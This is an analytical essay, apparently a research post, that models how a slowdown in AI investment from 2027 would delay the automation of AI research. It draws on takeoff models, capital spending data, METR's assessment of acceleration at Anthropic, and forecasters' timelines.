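Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that staff numbers would double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of the work by 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, based the parameter ranges mostly on educated guesses, and puts little weight on the exact date.

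If α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, both within the model's ranges, raising automation from 50% to 90% increases research output by a factor of 5^0.2, or about 1.4, because five times as many people work on each remaining task. One year of 2.6-fold compute growth raises output more, by a factor of 2.6^0.7, or about 1.95.

A company at 50% automation that missed one year of compute growth would therefore have to reach about 98% automation to make up for the lost research output. Its training runs would also be smaller, which would slow the growth of effective compute and so delay automation.

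The comparison is closer if labour matters more. With α at 0.35 and ζ at 0.65, raising automation from 50% to 90% multiplies research output by 1.76, still slightly less than the 1.86 from a year of compute growth.

The starting point of 50% automation may already be out of date. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. In the simplified model, a doubling corresponds to 50% automation. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the calculation's assumptions and conclusion.

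The average human or AI coder has much less compute than today in simulations that reach 99% automation around 2030, and about the same amount in simulations that reach it around 2035. Growth in compute still adds more to research output than growth in labour does, because many AI coders working in parallel achieve much less than the same amount of labour from people who each think faster.

The relative weight of labour and compute barely affects the model's date for 99% automation, because both inputs grow quickly. It would matter much more if compute stopped growing. With compute fixed, going from 50% to 99% automation raises research output 1.5-fold if labour's weight, α, is 0.1, and 3.9-fold if α is 0.35.

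In the equation, losing compute also reduces research output by the same proportion before and after automation. With ζ at 0.7, a tenfold cut in compute reduces output to a fifth whether AI does 10% or 99% of the work. This follows from the model's assumption that labour and compute multiply together, so it is not independent evidence. The AI Futures Project treats the two as slight complements, which makes experiments more important as labour becomes plentiful. Kwa considered this but found that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold during the period in question, too little to affect the results much.

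With METR's exponents, the formula for a tenfold cut gives results similar to those of the simulations. If ζ is 0.7, takeoff slows by a factor of 5.9 when β is 0.3 and 7.1 when β is 1.

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI or progress hits a wall. Kwa describes the wall as something like a slowdown in compute and staff growth around 2030, with no breakthroughs in architecture and no new ways to turn spending into better performance. A funding slump would directly cause only the slowdown in compute and staff growth, although companies short of compute might also find it harder to make the breakthroughs.

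### When investment does matter less

The estimates so far concern the proportional slowdown. In calendar time, a cut late in takeoff can still cause a much shorter delay, because less work remains. If the cut is permanent, the delay is roughly

delay = (N − 1) × time remaining

The time remaining is how long takeoff would have taken if compute had stayed at its earlier level. If N is 6, a company with two years left finishes ten years late. A company with one month left finishes about five months late, or somewhat later because progress is slowest just after the cut.

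One reader of the 2026 analysis had used the same approach to software efficiency to model military strikes on AI infrastructure. In that model, superintelligence was delayed by about 7.5 years if the leading developer lost 90% of its present and future compute and the AI supply chain was also attacked. The delay fell to six months if the strike came close to when the superintelligence would have finished training.

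Investors may also return, so the table below compares a permanent tenfold cut with one that lasts two years, after which the company gets all its compute back. It continues the worked example in which effective compute grows by one OOM a year without the cut.

| Takeoff remaining without the cut | Delay from a permanent cut | Delay from a two-year cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24 years | 19 months |
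| 2 years | 10 years | 19 months |
| 6 months | 2.9 years | 20 months |
| 1 month | 8 months | 8 months |

The timing of a two-year compute cut makes almost no difference until the last few months of takeoff. During the cut, the company makes about as much progress as it normally would in three months. When its compute returns, it makes up only about six weeks of the delay through its unusually good software.

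After automation, a company can need less growth in compute but still depend just as much on the chips it already has. Whether it needs any growth depends on whether software feedback sustains itself.

A company whose AI could complete the takeoff without more chips can still be slowed by a funding slump if it rents the chips it uses. A company that owns its chips and has strong software feedback can keep running the same AI researchers and experiments for years after investors stop paying for expansion, until the chips wear out or it runs short of money for electricity. A company that rents needs money every month just to keep its current compute. If investors withdraw and its revenue covers only a tenth of the rent, it faces the roughly sixfold slowdown.

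## How the models let investment respond to automation

So far, slumps in the worked example have started and ended on fixed dates. Real investors decide when to come back, and better AI is one of the things most likely to persuade them. The AI Futures Project and Kwa leave this out and give their models a fixed schedule for compute growth. In the Full Takeoff Model, investment speeds up once AI reaches a certain level of capability. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses the best level of investment for the whole world economy.

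The comparison uses the company that is three OOMs of effective compute from the automation threshold, with λ and β set to 1. Its compute normally grows by 0.5 OOM a year, and a slump halves that growth, either for two years or until something ends it. With the capability trigger, compute growth rises to 0.75 OOM a year once the company is halfway to the threshold. The planner also grows compute by 0.75 OOM a year, but only after a slump and until compute is back on its old path. These growth rates are invented. The table shows how many years the company takes to reach the threshold.

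| What determines spending | No slump | Two-year slump | Slump with no set end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Capability trigger | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Planner who catches up | 3.0 | 3.4 | does not arise |

The two-year slump delays the company by almost a year under the fixed schedule and by about 11 months with the trigger, so the trigger hardly helps. It delays the planner by only five months. The trigger helps much more in a slump with no set end, where it reduces the delay from 2.4 years to 1.1 by ending the slump.

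### Spending on a fixed schedule

A fixed schedule makes the effect of a slump easy to see because nothing else about spending changes. But the modeller has to choose how long the slump lasts, and that choice determines most of the delay. Whitfill and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they extended OpenAI's spending plans beyond 2030.

The compute growth schedule can also conflict with the rest of the forecast. In the median run of Kwa's model, AI does more than 99% of AI research by 2032, yet compute growth keeps slowing through the 2030s and 2040s. Physical limits, such as a shortage of chip factories, may justify slower growth. But if the limit is money, it is odd to assume that AI able to do nearly all AI research would attract no additional investment.

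### Investment that wakes up

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model around the expectation that investment would grow faster once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential. He expected this because investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions of dollars a year when he wrote, while he thought that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions to yearly world output. In the model, the wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. World labour income was about $50 trillion a year, so 6% of it is about $3 trillion.

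According to Open Philanthropy, the labour and equipment that people put into hardware research grow by about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% after it. Human labour in software research grows by about 20% a year before wake-up and 25% after. Worldwide spending on AI compute doubles every three years after wake-up, and the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run roughly triples every year until it reaches a cap. (The summary also gives this last rate as 72%, closer to a doubling.) Without AI automation, the effective compute of the largest training run then grows by about 0.7 OOM a year at first, and by about 0.4 OOM a year once the share of chips stops rising.

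Most of the early surge therefore comes from moving existing chips into one training run. Hardware research responds much more slowly because progress depends on cumulative spending. If growth in annual spending on hardware research rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. So wake-up could quickly offset a slump in which a developer stopped renting chips that other companies went on using. It would do much less to offset a slump in which chip makers cut research and cancelled factories.

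In the worked example, the slump with no set end delays wake-up from year 1.5 to year 2.5. The surge then makes up much of the lost compute, so the company reaches the threshold with only 5% less than it would have had without the slump, and its software grows about 10% more slowly. Under the fixed schedule, the same slump left it with 29% less compute and software growing about half as fast. With a trigger, takeoff therefore starts late but then runs at nearly its normal speed.

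This depends on investors responding as eagerly after a slump as they would have without one. If they had lost a lot of money and restored only the normal growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the company would reach the threshold after 4.2 years instead of 3.7.

The model does not explain why investors would respond to automation. Open Philanthropy lists this among the model's limitations, acknowledging that it leaves out companies' incentives to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after wake-up. Davidson has also said that the surge in investment could fail if AI companies captured so little of the value they create that they could not raise much more than about $5 billion for a training run, even after many investors had woken up.

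### What sets the date of wake-up

If a slump lasts until wake-up, its length depends on how much effective compute AI needs to automate 6% of tasks. A critic who read the model's code found that it derives this requirement from the requirement for full automation and the gap between 20% and full automation. The wider that gap, the further the requirements for easier tasks fall below the requirement for 20%.

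With Davidson's best guesses of 10^36 effective FLOP for full automation and 10^32 for 20% automation, the code puts the requirement for 6% automation at about 10^30.7. If a forecaster raises the requirement for full automation to 10^39 but leaves the one for 20% at 10^32, the gap between them grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and the requirement for 6% falls to about 10^29.7. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks.

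The critic also tried a change in the other direction, in which a clever algorithm takes AI from 20% to full automation with almost no extra compute. This delayed wake-up by three years. Wake-up dates under the two views of the hardest tasks therefore differ by more than five years, even though the 20% mark is the same. After the critic rewrote the code so that the requirements for easy tasks depend only on the 20% mark, neither change moved wake-up.

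Davidson's assumption is somewhat plausible, because if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, the ones below may be too. But Davidson also expected the gap between about 1% and 20% automation to be at least roughly as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, and the code makes the first gap much smaller. When the critic adjusted the alternative version to match that expectation, full automation came a little over two years earlier.

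In the worked example, if wake-up happens after 2.5 OOMs of progress instead of 1.5, the slump with no set end delays the threshold by two years instead of 1.1. A forecaster who relies on wake-up to end a slump should therefore vary the wake-up date separately rather than derive it from a formula about the hardest tasks.

The critic also said that AI might automate the easy tasks and then stall because developers lack good data for the harder ones, and that disappointed investors might then cut their spending. The Full Takeoff Model rules this out because its trigger can't be reversed once investors have responded to it.

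### A planner with the world's output to spend

Epoch AI designed *GATE* so that investment would depend on the value of automation. In the model, a planner divides world output at every moment between consumption and several kinds of investment, including chips, hardware research and software research, to maximise the discounted value of all future consumption. By default, the planner knows in advance how much automation any amount of compute will bring.

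The main brake on the planner is adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding quickly. If x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the planner pays this multiple of the ordinary price:

price multiple = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × x)

The parameter a sets how soon the extra costs begin, and χ (chi) sets how steeply they rise. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. With a at one year and χ at 3, chosen for easy arithmetic, each chip costs 1.6 times the ordinary price if the stock grows by half in a year, 2.3 times if it doubles, and seven times if it quadruples. Quadrupling the stock in one year therefore costs three times as much as doubling it two years in a row.

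So the planner starts building early and spreads the work out. After an interruption, it would want to catch up over several years. It would also have to replace old chips, since about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete every year. The catch-up in the table assumes that the planner takes two years to restore compute to its old path. The company crosses the threshold before those two years end.

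In the default run of *GATE*, the planner also immediately puts about a fifth of world output into AI, long before AI produces much of value. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. They explain this figure by the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and fully automated AI could produce much of that value. If it could produce all of it, reaching full automation six months sooner would be worth about $25 trillion before discounting.

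The five largest US technology companies spent about $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly a sixty-fifth of the planner's figure. Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap with two optional parts of the model. An "R&D wedge" makes the planner ignore most of the benefits of research, as a company would if its competitors could copy the results. This barely changed the model's investment figure for 2025. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowered the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still some 40 times what the five companies spent.

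Potlogea and Ho suggest several other explanations, including fear of regulation or special taxes, the cost of robots for physical tasks, and investors' reluctance to believe in anything so unusual. They can't say which matters most. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model could be wrong in ways investors can see. The possibility that the model is wrong deserves more weight, because the same default run has the world economy growing by 23% a year in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

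### Can the planner run out of credit?

In its basic form, *GATE* cannot represent a slump caused by a shortage of credit. The planner's only budget limit is that consumption and investment together cannot exceed world output. The model has no lenders, debts or separate companies that could go bankrupt, so building a data centre never depends on raising money from someone else.

A user can make the planner invest less by raising its discount rate, which reduces the weight placed on the future. But the rate stays the same throughout a run, so raising it lowers investment from the start rather than causing a sudden drop and a recovery.

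The uncertainty option comes closer because the planner's beliefs change. In the version that Potlogea and Ho ran, the planner assigns a 50% chance to automation never going beyond 30% of tasks, and invests more cautiously while that remains possible. When AI passes 30%, the planner learns that full automation is possible and plans accordingly, much as investors do at wake-up in the Full Takeoff Model.

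In every run, however, full automation is possible, so evidence can only make the planner more confident. The model therefore cannot produce the loss of investor confidence that usually starts a credit crunch.

A modeller could still cap investment for a few years, but would then be choosing how long the slump lasts, which was the main weakness of the fixed schedule. A planner that knew the cap was coming would also presumably buy extra chips beforehand, whereas real companies seldom prepare for a crash by spending more.

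The planner's choices show how quickly it would be worth rebuilding after a slump if money were no obstacle, so the 3.4 years in the table is an optimistic case. Potlogea and Ho also point out that the model doesn't allow a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, with AI improving rapidly while the economy grows at an ordinary pace. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much investment matters after AI research is automated.

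### Output that pays for more research

AI companies may eventually rely less on persuading investors, because automation brings in money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model of several research fields that help one another. In a technological feedback loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In an economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

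A stripped-down equation illustrates what a slump does to the economic loop. Suppose the world spends a share s of its output on research, and output rises with software efficiency as S^η. Then

growth of S = k × (s × S^η)^λ × S^(−β)

Progress accelerates if η × λ is larger than β. The share s does not appear in this condition, so permanently halving it doesn't change whether progress accelerates, but with λ at 1 every stage takes twice as long. If s keeps falling as output grows, the extra output adds less research money than it would if s stayed constant, which weakens the loop.

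The loop offers little protection against an investment slowdown before the automation threshold, when AI adds little to output and investors are paying for results they expect years later. It offers more protection as AI companies earn more, provided they keep enough of the gains. Investors' confidence may therefore matter less once automation is well under way, though compute still matters just as much.

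### What investors did up to 2026

Recent spending doesn't fit any of these rules well. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as spending on warehouses.

| Year | Capital spending of the five companies | Change from the year before |
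|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | +98% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | +44% |

The 2027 figure is the least certain, because none of the companies had published a forecast for that year.

In the Full Takeoff Model, worldwide spending on AI compute takes three years to double after wake-up, whereas these companies' spending was on course to double in one year. The two measures cover different things, but investors seem to have woken up already, and more abruptly than Davidson assumed. A slump now would therefore come after the surge in spending that follows wake-up, and the model does not include a second wake-up that would end the slump.

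The pattern of spending also doesn't look like what a planner with foresight would choose. Wachter and Wachter point out that, with the usual adjustment costs, companies that discover a single new opportunity invest most heavily at first and then slow down. Actual spending instead sped up through 2026, which fits investors who become more convinced as they see results, or who fear falling behind competitors.

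### The profits that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow along with their investment. They infer what the companies must believe by assuming that the investments at least break even. The companies start with $620 billion of AI capital before the boom and invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, while a quarter of their capital wears out each year. This leaves them with about 2.7 times as much capital as before the boom, which makes sense only if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

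Wachter and Wachter also assume that investors require a 15% return. Adding the 25% for wear, the capital has to earn 40% of its value every year. A stock of about $1,670 billion would therefore have to earn roughly $670 billion a year, about $420 billion to replace old equipment and $250 billion for investors. If the companies earn much less, investors have reason to stop paying for expansion.

Spending could also fall sharply without any panic. In the simplest version of the model, companies invest $1,715 billion in 2028 because they see a 50% chance of another jump in productivity the next year. If the jump doesn't come, they invest only $741 billion in 2029. If there is no jump in 2030 either, spending settles at about $441 billion a year, well under half of the 2027 estimate. The size of this drop depends on invented probabilities and on companies being able to adjust at once, but the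 mechanism is plausible. It also makes a slump's effect on takeoff harder to isolate, because if investors leave when AI stops improving quickly, research automation would have come late even if they had stayed.

The outcome is worse if companies have overinvested. Wachter and Wachter accept that the companies may have misjudged AI's productivity, as telecoms companies misjudged demand for fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Several companies may also be building for the same customers, each expecting to win them. If so, share prices would fall, some borrowers might fail to pay interest, and companies would let their stock of equipment shrink. None of the takeoff models generates this kind of credit-driven slump by itself.

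Long-term computing contracts make a company more dependent on rapid growth. Suppose a hypothetical AI developer has revenue of $10 billion a quarter and has committed to spend $500 billion on computing. That commitment equals twelve and a half years of revenue at the present rate. If revenue grows by 50% a quarter, the next four quarters bring in about $122 billion, and the commitment looks much more manageable. If revenue grows by only 10% a quarter, they bring in about $51 billion, and the company may need more money from investors just as they begin to doubt it.

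Commitments like these can delay a slump, since a company under contract has to keep paying after investors lose interest. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from about $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, with some starting as late as 2031. Contracts could make spending behave like a fixed schedule for a year or two, but they could also make the eventual drop more abrupt if a company can't pay.

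The estimate of Amazon's spending in 2027 is based partly on promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of its computing capacity. If either company ran short of money, Amazon would have less reason to buy chips, which could reduce the supply of compute for all AI developers.

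## How far AI research was already automated by late 2026

A slowdown starting in 2027 can postpone the start of research automation only if AI isn't already doing much of the research. In autumn 2026, the evidence conflicted. Google reported no significant speed-up in its own AI research, while METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Some of the confusion comes from mixing up three measures: the share of code AI writes, the share of research tasks it can do, and how much it speeds up the research.

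### Why AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure of automation to count, and it gives the most impressive numbers. AI wrote 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was completing 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind by September 2026, and puts the comparable figures for Anthropic and OpenAI at 80% to 90%.

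Programmers spend much of their time on work other than coding, however. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code is 25% to 35% of software development. If a project takes 100 hours, 30 of them on code, and AI takes over 90% of the coding, people can finish it in 73 hours, or 1.37 times as fast. If they also spend ten hours checking the AI's code, the project takes 83 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.2.

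Research speeds up by even less because it also needs compute for experiments. Under the labour weights in METR's simplified model, 20% more labour speeds up software progress by only 2% to 7%.

Bain's figure is for ordinary software development, and AI research may involve more or less coding. The calculation also assumes that researchers keep doing the same kind of work. Once code is easy to produce, they can choose projects that need a lot of it, which increases the benefit. But a Google employee quoted in 404 Media's *Google employees internally share memes about how its AI sucks* said that AI had relieved the bottleneck in writing code, and that testing, build times and human review had become the new bottlenecks, which is the same problem the calculation shows.

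The share of research tasks AI can do is harder to measure, partly because it depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of the software tasks that take people years, provided the results were easy to check and the tasks needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, it predicted that the limit would be tasks that take people hours or days. AI can already do very large tasks when a researcher can easily check the result and try again if it is wrong, but it is much less useful when checking requires an expensive training run.

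### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI was automating some components with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

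About 88% of code changes at DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to Huxiu, AI completed the other 12% with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The 88% doesn't measure how much of the work people did, because a change that needed three short replies counts the same as one that an engineer largely rewrote.

Weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next AI systems. By that definition, any lab whose researchers use coding agents is doing some recursive self-improvement, even if its overall pace hasn't changed.

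Both accounts could be true. AI might have helped with the Gemini 4 models without speeding up the whole process, or it might have helped more after Google collected the data for its report. More frequent releases don't show that progress sped up, because a lab can release models more often while improving them at the same yearly rate. The safety report is better evidence about speed because it compares capability with an earlier trend.

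### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's employee surveys and its data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

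According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the earlier pace is that of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from other labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

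A doubling of the rate of progress is surprisingly large if compute growth hasn't changed. Suppose compute and software each used to contribute half of the progress. For total progress to double, software has to improve three times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it makes software improve about 2.1 times as fast as it would without AI. In METR's simplified model, that requires about nine times as much labour, even with the highest weight on labour. Anthropic's staff reported only a fourfold gain in productivity when surveyed. With the lower estimate, a 1.4-fold speedup in total progress, the same calculation gives 3.5 times as much labour, which is much closer to the survey result.

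So the true acceleration may be closer to 1.4, or labour may matter more than the simplified model assumes. AI could also be improving research in ways that don't resemble extra labour, such as by helping people choose better experiments. Or progress on benchmarks with clear answers may have sped up more than progress on the harder work that AI research requires.

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In its share offering filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

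Google's steady trend makes it harder to treat Anthropic's pace as typical of the industry. It doesn't contradict METR's result, since one company can benefit more from AI than another.

### From programmers' speed to a date

A doubled pace still falls some way short of the Automated Coder. METR's time horizons are a weak basis for predicting when it will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

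In its Q2.5 update, the AI Futures Project therefore relied mainly on coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

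Estimates of current uplift vary widely. METR measured 1.04x to 1.2x in a study of developers, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April 2026. The table applies Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time to each figure. It also converts each uplift into f, the share of coding automated, using the formula uplift = 1/(1−f).

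| Estimate of coding uplift | Uplift today | Equivalent share of coding automated | Time to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study, low end | 1.04 | 4% | 44 months |
| METR's study, high end | 1.2 | 17% | 33 months |
| Kokotajlo | 2 | 50% | 21 months |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 75% | 13 months |

Even this range of uplifts moves the date by only about two and a half years. The doubling time matters at least as much, since a doubling time of ten months instead of five would turn Kokotajlo's 21 months into 42. Anthropic's surveys suggest faster growth, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Adjusting for the unusually strong model that staff were using in the second survey lengthened the project's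 estimate of the doubling time from about two months to three and a half.

The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the project estimates that the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect at the Automated Coder, assuming slower growth of five to seven times a year. This method could mislead them in a funding slump, because a company short of chips can serve fewer customers, so its revenue could stall even if its models were still getting better at coding.

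All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same forecasters chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously confirmed their existing views. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent.

### When forecasters expect the threshold

In the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon required at 80% reliability from three years to one after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed. The later update moved the forecasts slightly earlier. The project's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but a third forecaster at the project found these figures too confident and gave 60% and 80%.

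Kokotajlo also checked the forecast against *AI 2027*. Progress had been about 75% as fast as in that scenario. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in early 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree partly over parameters, but Lifland has said the largest remaining difference is in their intuitions. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents is leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it is further away. Lifland also allows for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

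All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The project made this assumption mainly to set aside government intervention. A funding slump beyond the gradual slowdown already in its model would make the dates later.

Forecasts differ by more than a decade. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Later that November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, on Patel's site, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

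Part of the gap comes from using different milestones. Full automation demands much more than an Automated Coder, so Erdil could accept an early date for automated coding and still expect full automation to take much longer. Patel was persuaded largely by AI's rapid advances in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Much of AI research can't be checked as easily, as the Redwood forecast suggests, so success in mathematics may not carry over as quickly.

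Some evidence suggests that AI is also improving at the less mechanical parts of research. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But these tests also used tasks with verifiable answers, so they don't show whether AI can choose good experiments when nobody knows the answer.

### What a slowdown from 2027 would interrupt

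If research automation has barely begun, a funding slowdown mostly postpones it. The next table uses the worked example with λ and β set to 1 and no help from AI before the threshold. Compute growth halves in January 2027, either for two years or permanently. Patel's "couple of years" counts as the end of 2028, and Erdil's median as the start of 2040.

| Forecast | Milestone | Delay if growth halves for two years | Delay if growth halves permanently |
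|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | 10 months | 1 year |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers by the end of 2028 | 11 months | 1.5 years |
| Lifland | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | 12 months | 2.9 years |
| Erdil | full automation in 2040 | 12 months | 12 years |

The 12-year delay for Erdil's milestone is based on growth staying at half its usual rate for 25 years, which is an extreme assumption. The table may also overstate the delays to the early milestones. If chips already on order kept growth normal through 2027, Kokotajlo's Automated Coder would arrive only about three months late.

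METR's assessment suggests a different starting point, at least for Anthropic, because AI there may already be speeding up the research that improves it. Under the law of software progress, a one-time boost from AI assistance fades as researchers use up the easier ideas. Suppose the boost triples the pace of software research and doubles overall progress. If the AI assistants then stop improving, overall progress falls within a year to 1.1 times its pace before the boost, or 1.3 times with λ and β at 0.5. To keep the doubled pace, the company needs AI assistants that keep improving.

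If compute growth halved while AI assistants stayed the same, progress after a year would be 36% slower than without the slowdown, compared with 40% slower for a company with no help from AI. AI assistance at this level therefore offers almost no protection against a funding slowdown. A slowdown would also make the assistants improve more slowly. Kokotajlo's numbers imply that the amount by which AI uplift exceeds 1 doubles with every six or so points on the capabilities index. If the index rose about 40% more slowly, each doubling would take about eight months instead of five.

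Both effects are likely in a slowdown that starts in 2027. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, but even the project's relatively early forecasts put an Automated Coder a year or more away. The slowdown would delay that milestone and reduce how much AI helps researchers before then. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If so, new spending cuts would have little time to affect compute.

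A slowdown in investment would also hurt some companies more than others. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is strongest at Anthropic, which is more vulnerable than Google because it rents most of its compute. Google has its own data centres and a profitable business to pay for them, but it found no significant acceleration in its research.
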